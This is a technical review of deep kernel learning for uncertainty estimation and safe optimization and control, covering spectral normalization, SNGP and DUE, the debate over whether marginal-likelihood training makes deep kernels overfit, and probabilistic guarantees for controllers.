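| Blocks | α | Least stretching L₁ | Most stretching L₂ | Possible effective lengthscales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.66 | 1.5 | 0.68 to 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 3.4 | 0.29 to 6 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.000006 | 14 | 0.07 to 160,000 |
| 12 | 0.95 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 3,000 | 0.0003 to 4 × 10¹⁵ |

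Van Amersfoort and colleagues used four layers and a bound of 0.95 in their small experiments. With these values, the theorem allows two settings one unit apart to end up only 0.000006 apart in feature space, which is effectively feature collapse. The theorem therefore does not rule out collapse, and if these networks avoid it, that is because training does not drive them to the worst case.

The bounds are looser still for images. Liu and colleagues set theirs to 6, and van Amersfoort and colleagues set theirs to 3. The theorem gives no positive lower limit once α reaches 1. Liu and colleagues explain that tighter bounds reduced accuracy, probably because the method controls the norm of convolutional layers (the usual layers for images) only roughly and other parts of the network rescale it. They recommend the smallest bound that keeps the original accuracy. *probly* (2026), a software library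 for uncertainty estimation, still runs SNGP with a bound of 6. *Developing Distance-Aware Physics-Constrained Probabilistic Frameworks for Industrial Prognostics* (2025) keeps its bound below 1, as the theorem requires.

A gradient penalty can also limit distortion, by raising the training loss when the local stretching departs from a target value. Van Amersfoort and colleagues find it less stable, and Liu and colleagues warn that it can push a residual network towards leaving its inputs unchanged. Reversible networks can guarantee both limits, but they need much more memory and can be hard to train.

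### Evidence that the constraint helps

Liu and colleagues' experiments better isolate the constraint's effect because every model uses the same image network. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better. The last column scores how well the model's uncertainty can be used to identify house numbers, where 1 is perfect.

| Model trained on CIFAR-10 | Calibration error | Same, on corrupted images | Detecting house numbers |
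|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.023 | 0.153 | 0.781 |
| Spectral normalization only | 0.025 | 0.178 | 0.974 |
| GP output only | 0.029 | 0.175 | 0.976 |
| Both (SNGP) | 0.018 | 0.090 | 0.990 |
| Ensemble of ten ordinary networks | 0.010 | 0.087 | 0.964 |

Each change alone made calibration slightly worse than the ordinary network's, but together they improved it and almost matched the ensemble on corrupted images. Adding the constraint to the GP version roughly halved calibration error on those images, but improved detection only from 0.976 to 0.990. On requests to a chatbot, adding the constraint cut calibration error from 0.075 to 0.014.

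Van Amersfoort and colleagues' model, DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation), extends the constraint to batch normalization, a rescaling step that stretched distances by factors of up to about 12 in the networks they examined. DUE also differs from SNGP in how it approximates the GP. SNGP uses a linear model on a fixed number of random features, and that model's uncertainty shrinks everywhere as data accumulate. In a one-dimensional example with a gap in the data, SNGP's error band across the gap was wide after 1,000 readings but had almost vanished after a million. DUE instead summarizes the data with a small set of representative points, and its band stayed wide. A safe learner with 30 readings can compute the GP exactly, so it needs neither approximation.

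DUE's medical test is closer to safe learning, because the model predicts a number and can decline to decide. The task is to predict how much each of about 750 infants would benefit from a treatment. When the model referred the most uncertain tenth of cases to an expert, its typical error on the rest was 0.48, compared with 0.91 when it referred a tenth at random. The corresponding errors for an ensemble of five networks were 0.76 and 1.14. Van Amersfoort and colleagues caution that DUE's uncertainty is not guaranteed to be correct, partly because some layers of their image network reduce resolution and so are not bi-Lipschitz.

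A more direct test requires knowing the correct uncertainty. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) took the inputs of 13 real data sets and generated the outputs from known families of random functions, so they could calculate the correct uncertainty for each prediction. They then ranked the test points by the correct uncertainty and by each model's estimate. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.65 for a version of SNGP and 0.38 for deep kernel learning without a constraint.

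Those two models also have different GP layers, so Wizgall and colleagues added spectral normalization to eight other neural-network methods. The correlation rose by 0.10 to 0.11 for the four that compute uncertainty from the features of a single network. Strong weight decay, a general way of keeping weights small, raised it by at most half as much. Spectral normalization made no difference for methods that measure disagreement between several networks. This is good evidence that preserving distances matters, not just regularization in general. But a rank correlation ignores the size of the estimates, so a model whose standard deviations were all ten times too small could still score perfectly.

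Preserving distances also helps only when unfamiliar inputs are far from the data. Wizgall and colleagues trained models on the chemical properties of white wines and used the models' uncertainty to pick out red ones. SNGP scored 0.976 and unconstrained deep kernel learning 0.867, where 0.5 is chance. Among red and white wines equally far from the training data, the scores fell to 0.547 and 0.469. An ensemble did best, at 0.666. A classifier trained on both colours reached 0.954, so the wines were still easy to tell apart. A sudden drop in safety just beyond the last safe reading poses the same difficulty, because the first unsafe settings are close to the data.

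*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a 2026 survey, nevertheless ranks SNGP among the strongest single-model methods, though it adds that SNGP does not represent the differences between separate networks that fit the data equally well. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a bi-Lipschitz deep kernel to guide exploration. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) looks for an alternative to spectral normalization. It connects feature collapse with neural collapse, the tendency of trained classifiers to give all examples of a class nearly the same features. It then uses measures of neural collapse to judge whether a network's features are suitable for estimating uncertainty.

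### The limit on steepness

Modelling a safety function with a steep boundary requires strong stretching in a narrow strip, but a distance-preserving network limits stretching. If the network stretches distances by at most a factor L and the base kernel has lengthscale ℓ, the effective lengthscale is at least ℓ/L everywhere. The correlation between two inputs is then at least as high as under a stationary kernel with lengthscale ℓ/L.

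This forces the GP to certify every point within 0.47ℓ/L of a tested input after a single noise-free reading of 1 there. For example, the plateau function is safe up to x = 0.225. With ℓ = 1, L = 5 and a reading at x = 0.2, the rule certifies every point up to at least x = 0.294, where the true value is −1. Stopping at 0.225 requires L to be at least 19, which four residual blocks cannot provide with any α below 1.

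Liu and colleagues recognize that a tight bound can shrink a residual block until it leaves its input almost unchanged, while a loose one no longer preserves distances. The loss of flexibility under a tight bound lowers the accuracy of their classifiers, and for a safety function it can make the error band too narrow at the cliff.

A shorter base lengthscale solves part of the problem. Suppose a user wants effective lengthscales between 0.05, for the cliff, and 1, for the plateau. Four residual blocks with α = 0.36 multiply distances by a factor between 0.17 and 3.4. With a fixed base lengthscale of 0.17, the effective lengthscale then always lies between 0.05 and 1. This range rules out the extreme forms of collapse but still includes the short lengthscale needed for the cliff.

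But the same limits allow a lengthscale of 1 at the cliff, where the GP's error was 6.7 standard deviations. Any pair of limits that allows a long lengthscale on the plateau allows an equally long one at the edge, because the limits apply everywhere. The learned lengthscale at the edge depends on the data, and plateau readings favour a long one. The limits also constrain only the network. If training adjusts ℓ as well, plateau readings can drive it towards infinity, and both ends of the range of allowed lengthscales then go to infinity too.

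The best bound varied widely in recent experiments. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes*, use a distance-preserving deep kernel to predict many related quantities at once. Spectral normalization improved the test likelihood on all five data sets for which they report results with and without it. On data from a robot arm with seven joints, the average negative log likelihood fell from 0.112 to −0.485 (lower is better), and the results varied much less between runs.

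| Bound on each layer's spectral norm | Robot arm | Brain recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −0.470 | not reported |
| 1.0 | −0.485 | not reported |
| 0.1 | −0.363 | 1.339 |
| 0.005 | not reported | 0.814 |
| 0.001 | not reported | 1.371 |

The best bound was 1.0 for the robot arm and 0.005 for the brain recordings, although the brain results varied so much between runs that the ranking of the bounds there is uncertain. With five residual layers and a bound of 0.005, the network can stretch distances by at most 2.5 per cent, so the kernel is almost stationary and could not represent a steep boundary next to a flat region.

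Jiang and colleagues compared the bounds on held-out data, with half of the robot-arm readings available for the comparison. A safe learner has no held-out readings from beyond the boundary, and on its plateau readings a tight bound would look at least as good as a loose one. It also cannot easily verify that its uncertainty grows with distance from the data. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (2025) notes that checking this over a continuous input space is generally intractable, and tests it at sampled points instead.

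## Does marginal-likelihood training make deep kernels overfit?

Researchers constrain deep kernels because the marginal likelihood alone does not reliably prevent overfitting. Andrew Gordon Wilson, Zhiting Hu, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Eric Xing, who named the method in 2016, expected it to. They wrote that a deep kernel's complexity is "automatically calibrated through the marginal likelihood", so users need neither regularization (such as a penalty on large weights) nor cross-validation. Experiments published in 2021 contradicted this. The four researchers replied in 2025 and identified a gap in the explanation published with those experiments. But their own formula implies that a flexible network can raise the marginal likelihood enormously by memorizing noise.

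### A jagged fit to 200 points

Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, began with a standard one-dimensional data set of 200 readings. Their network had hidden layers of 100 and 50 units and two output features. It had about 5,350 weights and biases, whereas an ordinary GP with a squared exponential kernel has only three parameters here. The network was still smaller than the one the 2016 paper had proposed for a data set of this size.

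The ordinary GP produced a smooth curve that fitted the readings well, while the deep kernel produced a jagged one that swung wildly outside the range of the data. The same network, trained without a GP to minimize squared error for the same number of steps, overfitted less than the deep kernel.

Five training runs from different starting weights produced different curves and marginal likelihoods. In the run shown in the paper, the learned kernel gave almost every pair of inputs a correlation close to one. Runs with weaker correlations reached lower marginal likelihoods. The overfitting was substantially worse on a smaller sample of the same data, which suggests that a safe learner with thirty trials would also be at risk.

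### The data-fit term at the optimum

Ober and colleagues explain this through the two main terms of the log marginal likelihood, the data fit and the determinant. Almost every kernel in use has an adjustable prior variance s², so the kernel matrix is K = s²K̂, where K̂ is the matrix before scaling. The noise variance can likewise be written as τ² = s²τ̂², where τ̂² is the relative noise variance. For n readings, the log marginal likelihood is then, apart from a constant,

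−(n/2) log s² − ½ log |K̂ + τ̂²I| − yᵀ(K̂ + τ̂²I)⁻¹y / (2s²).

Setting the derivative with respect to s² to zero gives the best prior variance:

s² = yᵀ(K̂ + τ̂²I)⁻¹y / n.

With this value, the last term, which measures data fit, equals exactly −n/2. Van Amersfoort and colleagues base their explanation of feature collapse on this result. It holds for every kernel with an adjustable prior variance and noise level, so two fully trained GPs can differ only in the first two terms. In the 200-point problem, the data-fit term settled near −100 in all five runs, consistent with the proposition.

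Ober and colleagues then argue that training cannot reduce s² much, because a smaller prior variance would worsen the fit. Training would therefore mainly reduce the determinant |K̂ + τ̂²I|, by correlating the tested inputs as strongly as possible, whether or not their values are related. They point out that an ordinary kernel has too few parameters for this to cause much trouble, but a network can correlate all the inputs and still fit the readings.

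### Better objectives and worse predictions

The researchers repeated the comparison on five public regression data sets. The table gives averages per data point over 20 random splits into training and test data. The objective is the log marginal likelihood or a lower bound on it. The test score is the log probability density the model assigned to held-out outputs. Higher values are better for both. The ordinary GP is sparse, meaning it summarizes the data with a small set of representative points. "Full" means each training step used all the data, and "mini" means each step used a small random batch.

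| Data set | Objective: ordinary GP | DKL, full | DKL, mini | Test score: ordinary GP | DKL, full | DKL, mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | −1.66 | 2.47 | 0.47 | −0.33 | −67.55 | −1.12 |
| Energy | −0.07 | 3.01 | 1.21 | 0.15 | −2.63 | 1.22 |
| Kin40K | 0.14 | 1.41 | 2.62 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.73 |
| Power | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.07 | −0.02 | 0.16 |
| Protein | −1.06 | −0.32 | −0.35 | −1.00 | −1.86 | −1.29 |

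On Boston, a set of about 500 house-price records, full-batch DKL had by far the best objective but by far the worst test score, −67.55. Its typical error was only slightly larger than the ordinary GP's, 0.41 compared with 0.37. The score was so low because the error bars were much too narrow. If the reported standard deviation had been the same at every test point, that score would imply a typical error of about twelve standard deviations.

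Full-batch DKL also had a better objective and a worse test score than minibatch DKL on Energy, Power and Protein. Kin40K is the exception, which Ober and colleagues attribute to the data set's low noise and simplicity. The full-batch model may also have had less time to overfit, because they limited its training to 8,000 steps, while minibatch training on a data set of that size took several times as many.

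These results give mixed support to the claim that a deep kernel can overfit more than an ordinary network. With full-batch training, the deep kernel had a lower test score than the network on Energy, Power and Protein, but a higher one on Kin40K and on Boston, where the network scored −132.

### The 2025 reply

*Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (Wilson, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the determinant argument would apply to almost any kernel. An ordinary squared exponential kernel has a tiny determinant when its lengthscale is very long. If training mainly reduced the determinant, ordinary GPs would always learn such lengthscales and their predictions would be almost straight lines, which doesn't happen in practice.

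They trace the error to the treatment of s². Its best value depends on the readings and on every other kernel parameter, so it changes as the network changes. Substituting the formula for s² into the objective leaves this quantity to minimize:

(n/2) log( yᵀ(K̂ + τ̂²I)⁻¹y / n ) + ½ log |K̂ + τ̂²I|.

The first term contains the readings, so the data fit still influences the choice of kernel even though the original data-fit term is fixed at −n/2. Wilson and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether a flexible kernel would over-correlate the data. The formula for s² already appears in the 2021 proof, but the argument that follows the proof leaves out what the formula implies.

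The reply contains no new experiments. It also accepts that training on the marginal likelihood can cause overfitting when a model does not account for uncertainty in its parameters. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how this overfitting happens and how often it matters in practice.

### A feature that copies the readings

The reply's formula lets us check whether the restored data-fit term prevents overfitting. The table compares three kernels on 100 readings with mean zero and mean square 1, assuming a relative noise variance of 0.01. A lower total is better. The third kernel is a linear kernel on a single feature, K̂ᵢⱼ = φ(xᵢ)φ(xⱼ), where the network has learned to make φ(xᵢ) equal to the reading yᵢ at every tested input. Ober and colleagues note that deep kernels with a linear base kernel are among the most popular.

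| Kernel | First term (contains the readings) | Second term (determinant) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correlation between inputs | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Perfect correlation between all inputs | 230.3 | −225.7 | 4.6 |
| One feature equal to the readings | −230.3 | −225.7 | −455.9 |

The second row supports Wilson and colleagues. Correlating unrelated readings lowers the determinant term by about 226, but raises the first term by slightly more, so the total gets worse. A squared exponential kernel with a very long lengthscale has the same effect, which is why training an ordinary GP does not produce such a lengthscale when the readings vary.

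The third row has the same determinant, but the first term falls too. The log marginal likelihood is about 456 nats (units of natural logarithm) higher than under the uncorrelated kernel, so the readings are roughly 10¹⁹⁸ times more probable. Slightly more than half of the gain comes from the term that Wilson and colleagues restored. This kernel makes the best s² about a hundred times smaller without harming the fit, so the claim that training has little freedom to reduce s² is also wrong. The kernel still over-correlates the data, because every pair of readings has a correlation of 1 or −1.

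The calculation doesn't use the relation between inputs and readings, so the gain is the same if the readings are pure noise. The correct model would then predict zero everywhere with a noise standard deviation of 1, but the fitted model's noise standard deviation is 0.01. A new measurement would typically differ from the fitted model's prediction by at least 1, or about a hundred of its standard deviations.

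The reply therefore corrects the derivation but does not undermine the experimental results. The calculation shows only that a memorizing network would score very well. The evidence that training finds solutions of this kind comes from the experiments.

Wilson also co-wrote *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022), which describes the same problem in general terms. A model that can generate essentially only the observed data counts as simple and has a high marginal likelihood, yet it may predict new data poorly. Lotfi and colleagues demonstrated this by using marginal likelihood to train a GP whose prior mean was a small neural network. The network overfitted, and the GP made poor, overconfident predictions outside the range of the data. *Meta-learning Adaptive Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes for Molecular Property Prediction*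 (2022) likewise warns that a deep kernel can overfit while its determinant term suggests low complexity.

Lotfi and colleagues also examine theorems that link a high marginal likelihood to good predictions. These theorems apply only when the user fixes the model before seeing the data. Extending the guarantee to k candidate models adds log k to the complexity penalty. A gradient search over network weights ranges over infinitely many candidates, so the theorems no longer give a guarantee.

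Memorizing readings on a plateau does not require a flexible network. If every reading is exactly 1, a feature equal to the readings is constant, so collapsing the features or making the lengthscale infinite gains the full 456 nats. Wilson and colleagues' point about ordinary GPs therefore holds only when the readings vary.

A minimum noise level limits the gain but may not prevent memorization. Without a minimum, each hundredfold cut in the relative noise variance adds another 228 nats to the gain. *Building heterogeneous multistep workflows in automated microscopy* (2026) trains the network and the kernel together by marginal likelihood. It keeps the noise variance of standardized readings above 0.0001, almost exactly the value in the memorizing solution above. It also keeps the lengthscales between 0.03 and 30, but shrinking or enlarging a network's features can offset such limits.

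### Independent evidence

In *Guided Deep Kernel Learning* (2023), Achituve, Chechik and Fetaya tested deep kernels on three small data sets, following the 2021 training procedure with some changes. The predictions were accurate on both training and test data, but the error bars were unreliable. On Boston, the test score was about −550. They calculated this score in the original price units, so it is not comparable with the earlier −67.55, but it shows the same severe overconfidence. When they trained on 50 to 800 examples from data sets with many inputs, the deep kernel again overfitted strongly, and sometimes even its mean predictions were much worse than those of other methods.

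No one appears to have published a direct test of the reply's argument since September 2025. Researchers continue to treat the overconfidence as real. Jiang and colleagues, for example, cite the 2021 results as a reason to constrain their network. The gains they report from spectral normalization are consistent with that view but don't establish why overfitting occurs. *Meta-Learning Theory-Informed Inductive Biases using Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes* attributes the overfitting to the combination of deep learning and the marginal likelihood. The paper's own kernel, trained on many related tasks, kept a reasonable error band after 1,400 readings, while the error band of a squared exponential GP had almost vanished near the data.

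### Minibatches and frozen networks

Ober and colleagues attribute the good published results of deep kernel learning mainly to minibatches. Each training step uses a different random sample of the data, which makes it harder for the network to fit particular readings exactly. The regression results suggest this too, but on Boston and Energy the minibatch version also replaced the exact GP with a sparse one, so batch size was not the only difference.

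Their image experiments isolate the effect of batch size better. One task was to predict a person's age from a photograph, with 20,000 faces for training, and the other was to classify CIFAR-10 images. The researchers first trained an ordinary network, then replaced its last layer with a GP. In one version they froze the network and trained only the GP, and in the other they trained both together. The large batch was 200 for faces and 500 for CIFAR-10. The table gives test scores averaged over three runs, and "augmented" means training also used shifted and mirrored copies of the images.

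| Task | Trained together, batch of 100 | Large batch | Frozen network, batch of 100 | Large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | −4.74 | −10.43 | −7.55 | −5.36 |
| Faces, augmented | −0.76 | −1.55 | −0.92 | −0.63 |
| CIFAR-10 | −1.13 | −1.45 | −1.14 | −1.07 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | −0.64 | −0.84 | −0.68 | −0.67 |

Larger batches lowered the test score in all four cases when the network and GP trained together, but not when the network was frozen. On the unaugmented faces, the larger batch improved the training objective from 1.03 to 1.43 and reduced the typical error from 0.38 to 0.34. But the test score fell from −4.74 to −10.43, so the error bars became far too narrow even though the predictions became more accurate. This drop is uncertain because the standard errors are 1.35 and 2.94, but the other three drops are much larger than their standard errors.

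With small batches, training everything together was at least as good as freezing the network, but with large batches the frozen network did better on all four tasks. Freezing therefore seems safer when the user can't tune the batch size on held-out data, although the frozen network's scores on unaugmented faces also varied widely between runs.

Wilson and colleagues recommend freezing as one option but disagree about minibatches, which they say are often unnecessary. They report that full-batch training regularly performs well, even in online learning with small data sets, and cite a 2024 study as an example. Both views on minibatches may be true, since results depend heavily on the network, the data and the length of training.

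Neither remedy is especially well suited to a safe learner with thirty readings, which leave little room for smaller batches. Pretraining a network on a plateau could itself produce nearly constant features, so a frozen network is more useful if its training data come from elsewhere and include steep boundaries.

Wilson and colleagues also suggest weight decay. Ober and colleagues had used a small amount in the regression experiments, and the deep kernels still overfitted. Ober's doctoral thesis, *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models*, explains why. Weight decay shrinks the weights and so brings the features closer together, but the GP's lengthscale can shrink to match, which leaves the correlations unchanged.

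### The conditional marginal likelihood

Lotfi and colleagues propose a different training objective. The log marginal likelihood is a sum of predictions, each for one reading given all the readings before it:

log p(y) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁).

The first few predictions use almost no data, so they are a poor guide to how well the model will predict with the full data set. The conditional marginal likelihood leaves them out and starts the sum at the mth reading. In their experiments with deep kernels, Lotfi and colleagues conditioned on 90 per cent of the training data and scored the predictions for the rest. With 100 readings, the GP would be conditioned on 90 and predict the other ten.

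They trained deep kernels on random samples of 100 to 700 readings from public regression data sets. The conditional objective gave lower test errors than the ordinary one when readings were few, and the gap closed as the number grew. It also gave better test log likelihoods for models trained on 300 readings. When they trained on some people's faces and estimated the head positions of others, the conditional objective reduced the mean squared error from 0.12 to 0.066 with one kernel and from 0.10 to 0.076 with another.

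Ober's thesis disputes what these results mean. Lotfi and colleagues trained their models for only 100 steps, which Ober considers far too few. The comparison may therefore reflect which objective improves faster early in training rather than which gives the better final model. Ober also objects that the new objective has no clear probabilistic interpretation and requires the user to choose m.

Lotfi and colleagues expect their objective to help with underfitting but not with overfitting, because training still adjusts the network to fit the readings it is supposed to predict. For example, if the one-feature kernel's feature equals all 100 readings, the kernel predicts the last ten almost perfectly from the first 90, even when all of them are noise. Its conditional log likelihood is then about 51 nats higher than that of the correct model.

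Achituve and colleagues tried a similar held-out objective. At each training step, they split the data at random and trained the network to predict one part from the other. On Boston, the average test score was still −499, with a standard deviation of 229 between runs.

Their own method adds a second GP as a guide, with a kernel that comes from an infinitely wide neural network and stays fixed during training. For each held-out reading, the deep kernel has to fit the value while keeping its predicted mean and standard deviation close to the guide's. Where the guide's standard deviation is large, the penalty for a narrow error band therefore outweighs the improvement in fit. This method raised the test score on Boston to −2.49. On the full CIFAR-10 data, it reduced calibration error from 0.03 to 0.01, compared with 0.03 for a network with spectral normalization. The protection depends on the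 guide, which may itself be overconfident about a cliff beyond the last reading.

Lotfi and colleagues also generated 100 data sets from an ordinary GP with a lengthscale of 4 and estimated the lengthscale from each. On average, the marginal likelihood overestimated it, particularly with fewer than 20 readings, and the conditional version had the same problem. The first trials of a tuning experiment fall in that range.

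### Averaging over the network's weights

The most thorough remedy is to average over many plausible networks instead of choosing one. Networks that fit the tested inputs equally well give different predictions elsewhere, so averaging over them widens the error band there. Averaging over sampled lengthscale functions or warps has the same effect.

Ober and colleagues tested this on their 200-point problem using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which samples the network's weights together with the lengthscale, prior variance and noise level. They discarded the first 10,000 samples and kept every tenth of the next 1,000. The jagged curve disappeared, and outside the range of the data the error band was even wider than the ordinary GP's. The model didn't overfit the smaller sample either.

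This method is too slow for large image sets, so they used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) for those. SGLD adds random noise to each training step, which keeps the weights moving among plausible values instead of settling. It needs little extra training time, but the user has to store many networks and run them all for each prediction. The table compares the resulting test scores with those of single networks trained with a batch size of 100 and without augmented images.

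| Model | Faces | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, single | −48.73 | −2.05 |
| Ordinary network, averaged | 0.39 | −1.89 |
| Deep kernel, single (pretrained, then trained together) | −4.74 | −1.13 |
| Deep kernel, averaged | 0.42 | −1.11 |

On faces, averaging made a very large difference, and the deep kernel's typical test error also fell from 0.38 to 0.16. The ordinary network did almost as well once averaged, so the GP layer added little. On CIFAR-10, most of the improvement came from the GP layer and only a little from averaging. A frozen network with a large batch scored −1.07, slightly better than the averaged deep kernel, with much less computation.

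The strongest evidence for averaging therefore comes from the small one-dimensional problem, which is also the closest in size to safe learning. But the function in that problem varied across the tested range. If all the readings came from a plateau, the band beyond the last reading would again depend mainly on the prior, now the prior on the weights. Ober and colleagues used a prior variance of 1 for each weight and did not test whether this prior allows for sudden drops.

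Sampling also takes time between trials. *Work While They Sleep* (Sutter, Comas-Leon and colleagues, 2026) reduces this delay by sampling while the current experiment is still running. When the result arrives, the method keeps the existing samples and weights each one in proportion to how well it predicted the new reading. With a deep kernel, this cut the wait for the next suggestion by a factor of 70 to 110 compared with ordinary sampling. The method optimized as well as full sampling on 15 test functions and three sets of experimental data. None of these tests included a safety constraint.

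The shortcut works best when experiments are slow, like the antenna tests, and is least reliable after a surprising reading. If most of the sampled kernels predicted the new reading badly, a few samples receive nearly all the weight, and the average is again close to a single fitted kernel. Sutter and colleagues detect this by calculating the effective number of samples, which is one divided by the sum of the squared weights. In safe learning, the first reading from the edge of a cliff would be such a surprise, so the learner should draw new samples before it certifies another point.

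## Deep kernels in safe control and safe optimization

Engineers have used deep kernels to compute controllers with a stated probability of completing a task safely, and to tune new machines using data from similar ones. In most of these experiments, deep kernels predicted more accurately than stationary ones. But the stated probabilities hold only if the learned kernel describes the real system correctly. A brief search found no published experiment comparing how often a safe learner violates its constraint with a deep kernel and with a stationary one.

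### A controller with a stated probability of success

Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *Promises of Deep Kernel Learning for Control Synthesis*, use a deep kernel to learn how a system moves. Its state x, such as a car's position and heading, changes at each time step according to

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)) + v(k),

where u is one of a few available actions, v is Gaussian noise and f is unknown. The task is a logical formula. In the car example, the car must eventually reach a goal region, never touch a parked car and never leave the map.

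For each action, the researchers train a network to predict the next state and then freeze it. A GP with a squared exponential kernel takes the network's outputs as features and predicts the true next state. In the version that worked best, each state variable has its own GP, whose only input is the network's prediction of that variable.

A guarantee has to cover every state, not just the tested ones, so the researchers divide the state space into cells. Within each cell they bound the network from above and below by linear functions, which gives a box that contains every feature value the cell can produce. They then bound the GP's mean and variance over that box and use these bounds to calculate lower and upper limits on the probability of moving from that cell to any other in one step.

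The result is an interval Markov decision process, a finite model that gives a range of probabilities for each move instead of a single number. A standard algorithm chooses the actions that maximize the probability of completing the task when every move takes the least favourable probability in its range. Each starting cell has lower and upper bounds on the probability of success. Where these bounds are far apart, the method splits the cells and repeats the calculation.

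### Gains over a stationary kernel

The table gives each model's largest prediction error over 100,000 test points, followed by its largest predicted standard deviation. GP predictions become slow to compute with many readings, so every model based its predictions on a small subset of the data. The last two columns differ in how much data the researchers used to train the network.

| State variables | Readings in subset / in total | Stationary GP | Deep kernel, network trained on subset | Deep kernel, network trained on all data |
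|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 / 1,000 | 0.68, 0.35 | 0.20, 0.14 | 0.17, 0.13 |
| 3 | 400 / 10,000 | 1.85, 0.53 | 0.17, 0.16 | 0.09, 0.15 |
| 5 | 250 / 50,000 | 0.75, 0.78 | 0.23, 0.18 | 0.13, 0.18 |

Most of the improvement came from the deep kernel, since it was much more accurate even when its network was trained only on the subset. The stationary GP was also overconfident in places. On the system with three state variables, its largest error was at least 3.5 times its predicted standard deviation at that point. The table does not show whether the deep kernels were overconfident, because it gives only each model's largest error and largest standard deviation, which may occur at different points.

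For the car, which has three state variables, the deep kernel guaranteed at least a 95 per cent chance of success from 43 per cent of the state space, compared with 37 per cent for the stationary GP. It also reduced the share of the space where the method was inconclusive from 20 to 13 per cent, and the computation time from 82 hours to about 7.5. With five state variables, the stationary GP was too slow to use, while the deep kernel gave the same guarantee for 44 per cent of the space. With two state variables, the choice of model made little difference to the controller.

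Reed and colleagues also simulated the controllers 1,000 times from each of several starting regions. For the car, every run from a region with a lower limit of 0.98 succeeded, and no run from a region with an upper limit of zero stayed safe. These results agree with the stated limits but cover only a few of the roughly 39,000 cells.

### The assumption behind the guarantee

The proof assumes that f is a sample from a GP with the learned deep kernel. Reed and colleagues describe this as a standard smoothness assumption and note that a GP with a squared exponential kernel can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily well. With a deep kernel, that is true of functions of the features but not necessarily of functions of the original state, because if the network maps two states to the same features, every function in the model has the same value at both.

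This restriction matters most in the version that worked best. Each of its GPs receives a single number, and any continuous function from a region with two or more dimensions to a single number must give many different states the same value. Suppose the network predicts 0.5 for two states whose true next values are 0.4 and 0.6. The GP can only treat the difference as noise, and with enough readings its estimate for both states settles near 0.5 with almost no uncertainty. The assumption therefore holds only if the network's prediction determines the true value.

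The researchers warn that a poorly trained network can make the kernel understate uncertainty, and this happened in one of their tests. For one of the four actions in the system with two state variables, only 21 per cent of the predictions were within two standard deviations of the truth, when about 95 per cent should have been. If the errors were roughly Gaussian, the reported standard deviations were three to eight times too small, depending on whether the 21 per cent counts the two variables together or separately. Adding a layer to the network or changing the training settings raised the share above 95 per cent. The researchers found the fault by comparing the predictions with the true dynamics, which they knew because the system was simulated. On a real machine, an engineer would need held-out measurements to detect it, because the limits calculated from a bad kernel look as precise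 as those from a good one.

The method makes another approximation, which affects stationary kernels too. At every time step, it adds the GP's variance to the noise, as if f were redrawn each time. The real f is fixed, so the same error recurs whenever the system returns to the same place. For example, half of the plausible functions might move the car from a certain cell to the goal, while the other half leave it where it is. If f were redrawn at each step, the car would have a 97 per cent chance of reaching the goal within five steps, but the correct figure is 50 per cent.

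### Choosing the kernel with the same readings

The usual confidence theorems assume that the user fixes the kernel before seeing the data. For any one such kernel, the readings are unlikely to be so misleading that the true function lies outside the confidence band. But a search over many kernels tends to select one that fits the readings well by chance, and its band is too narrow.

Suppose ten readings are pure noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a search tries 1,000 unrelated features. Each feature has about a one in a thousand chance of a correlation stronger than 0.87 with the readings, so on average the search finds one such feature. A model that uses it appears to explain three quarters of the variance and estimates the remaining noise at 0.5. The feature predicts nothing at new inputs, where the typical error is 1.3, or 2.7 times the model's estimate. A wider band can correct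 for a search over a finite list of kernels, such as the Beta warps, but not for a search over the infinitely many settings of a neural network.

The engineer can solve this part of the problem by selecting the feature using the first ten readings and fitting the model to ten new ones. The typical correlation is then only about 0.3, and the model estimates the noise at about 0.94, close to the true value. The kernel no longer depends on the readings used to compute the posterior, so the standard theorems apply again.

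However, those theorems still require a known limit on the function's norm under the learned kernel, which separate data do not provide. If the function falls by 2 between two settings whose features are a thousandth of a lengthscale apart, its norm is at least 2,000. If the two settings have the same features, the function is outside the kernel's RKHS, so no such limit exists. Separate data also cannot reveal a drop in a region that neither set of readings covers.

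Reed and colleagues made predictions from a subset of the readings they had used to train the network. They could have held out 250 of the 50,000 readings for prediction and lost almost no training data. They would also have needed to choose the lengthscale and prior variance without the held-out readings, or to account for that choice in the band. A safe learner with 30 trials cannot easily spare any readings, so its pre-training data would have to come from a simulator or other machines.

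The method also assumes that the data are independent samples of the system, collected before the controller is computed. It therefore offers a safe way to use existing data but doesn't address how to collect it safely.

### Deep kernels trained on similar systems

In *Optimizing Closed-Loop Performance with Data from Similar Systems*, Chakrabarty (2022) trained a deep kernel on 20 simulated control systems with different parameters, using 50 evaluations of each. Training maximized the summed log marginal likelihood of all the systems. This makes memorization harder, because a feature that copies one system's readings does not fit the other 19. For a new system, the method keeps the network and kernel parameters fixed and only conditions the GP on the new readings.

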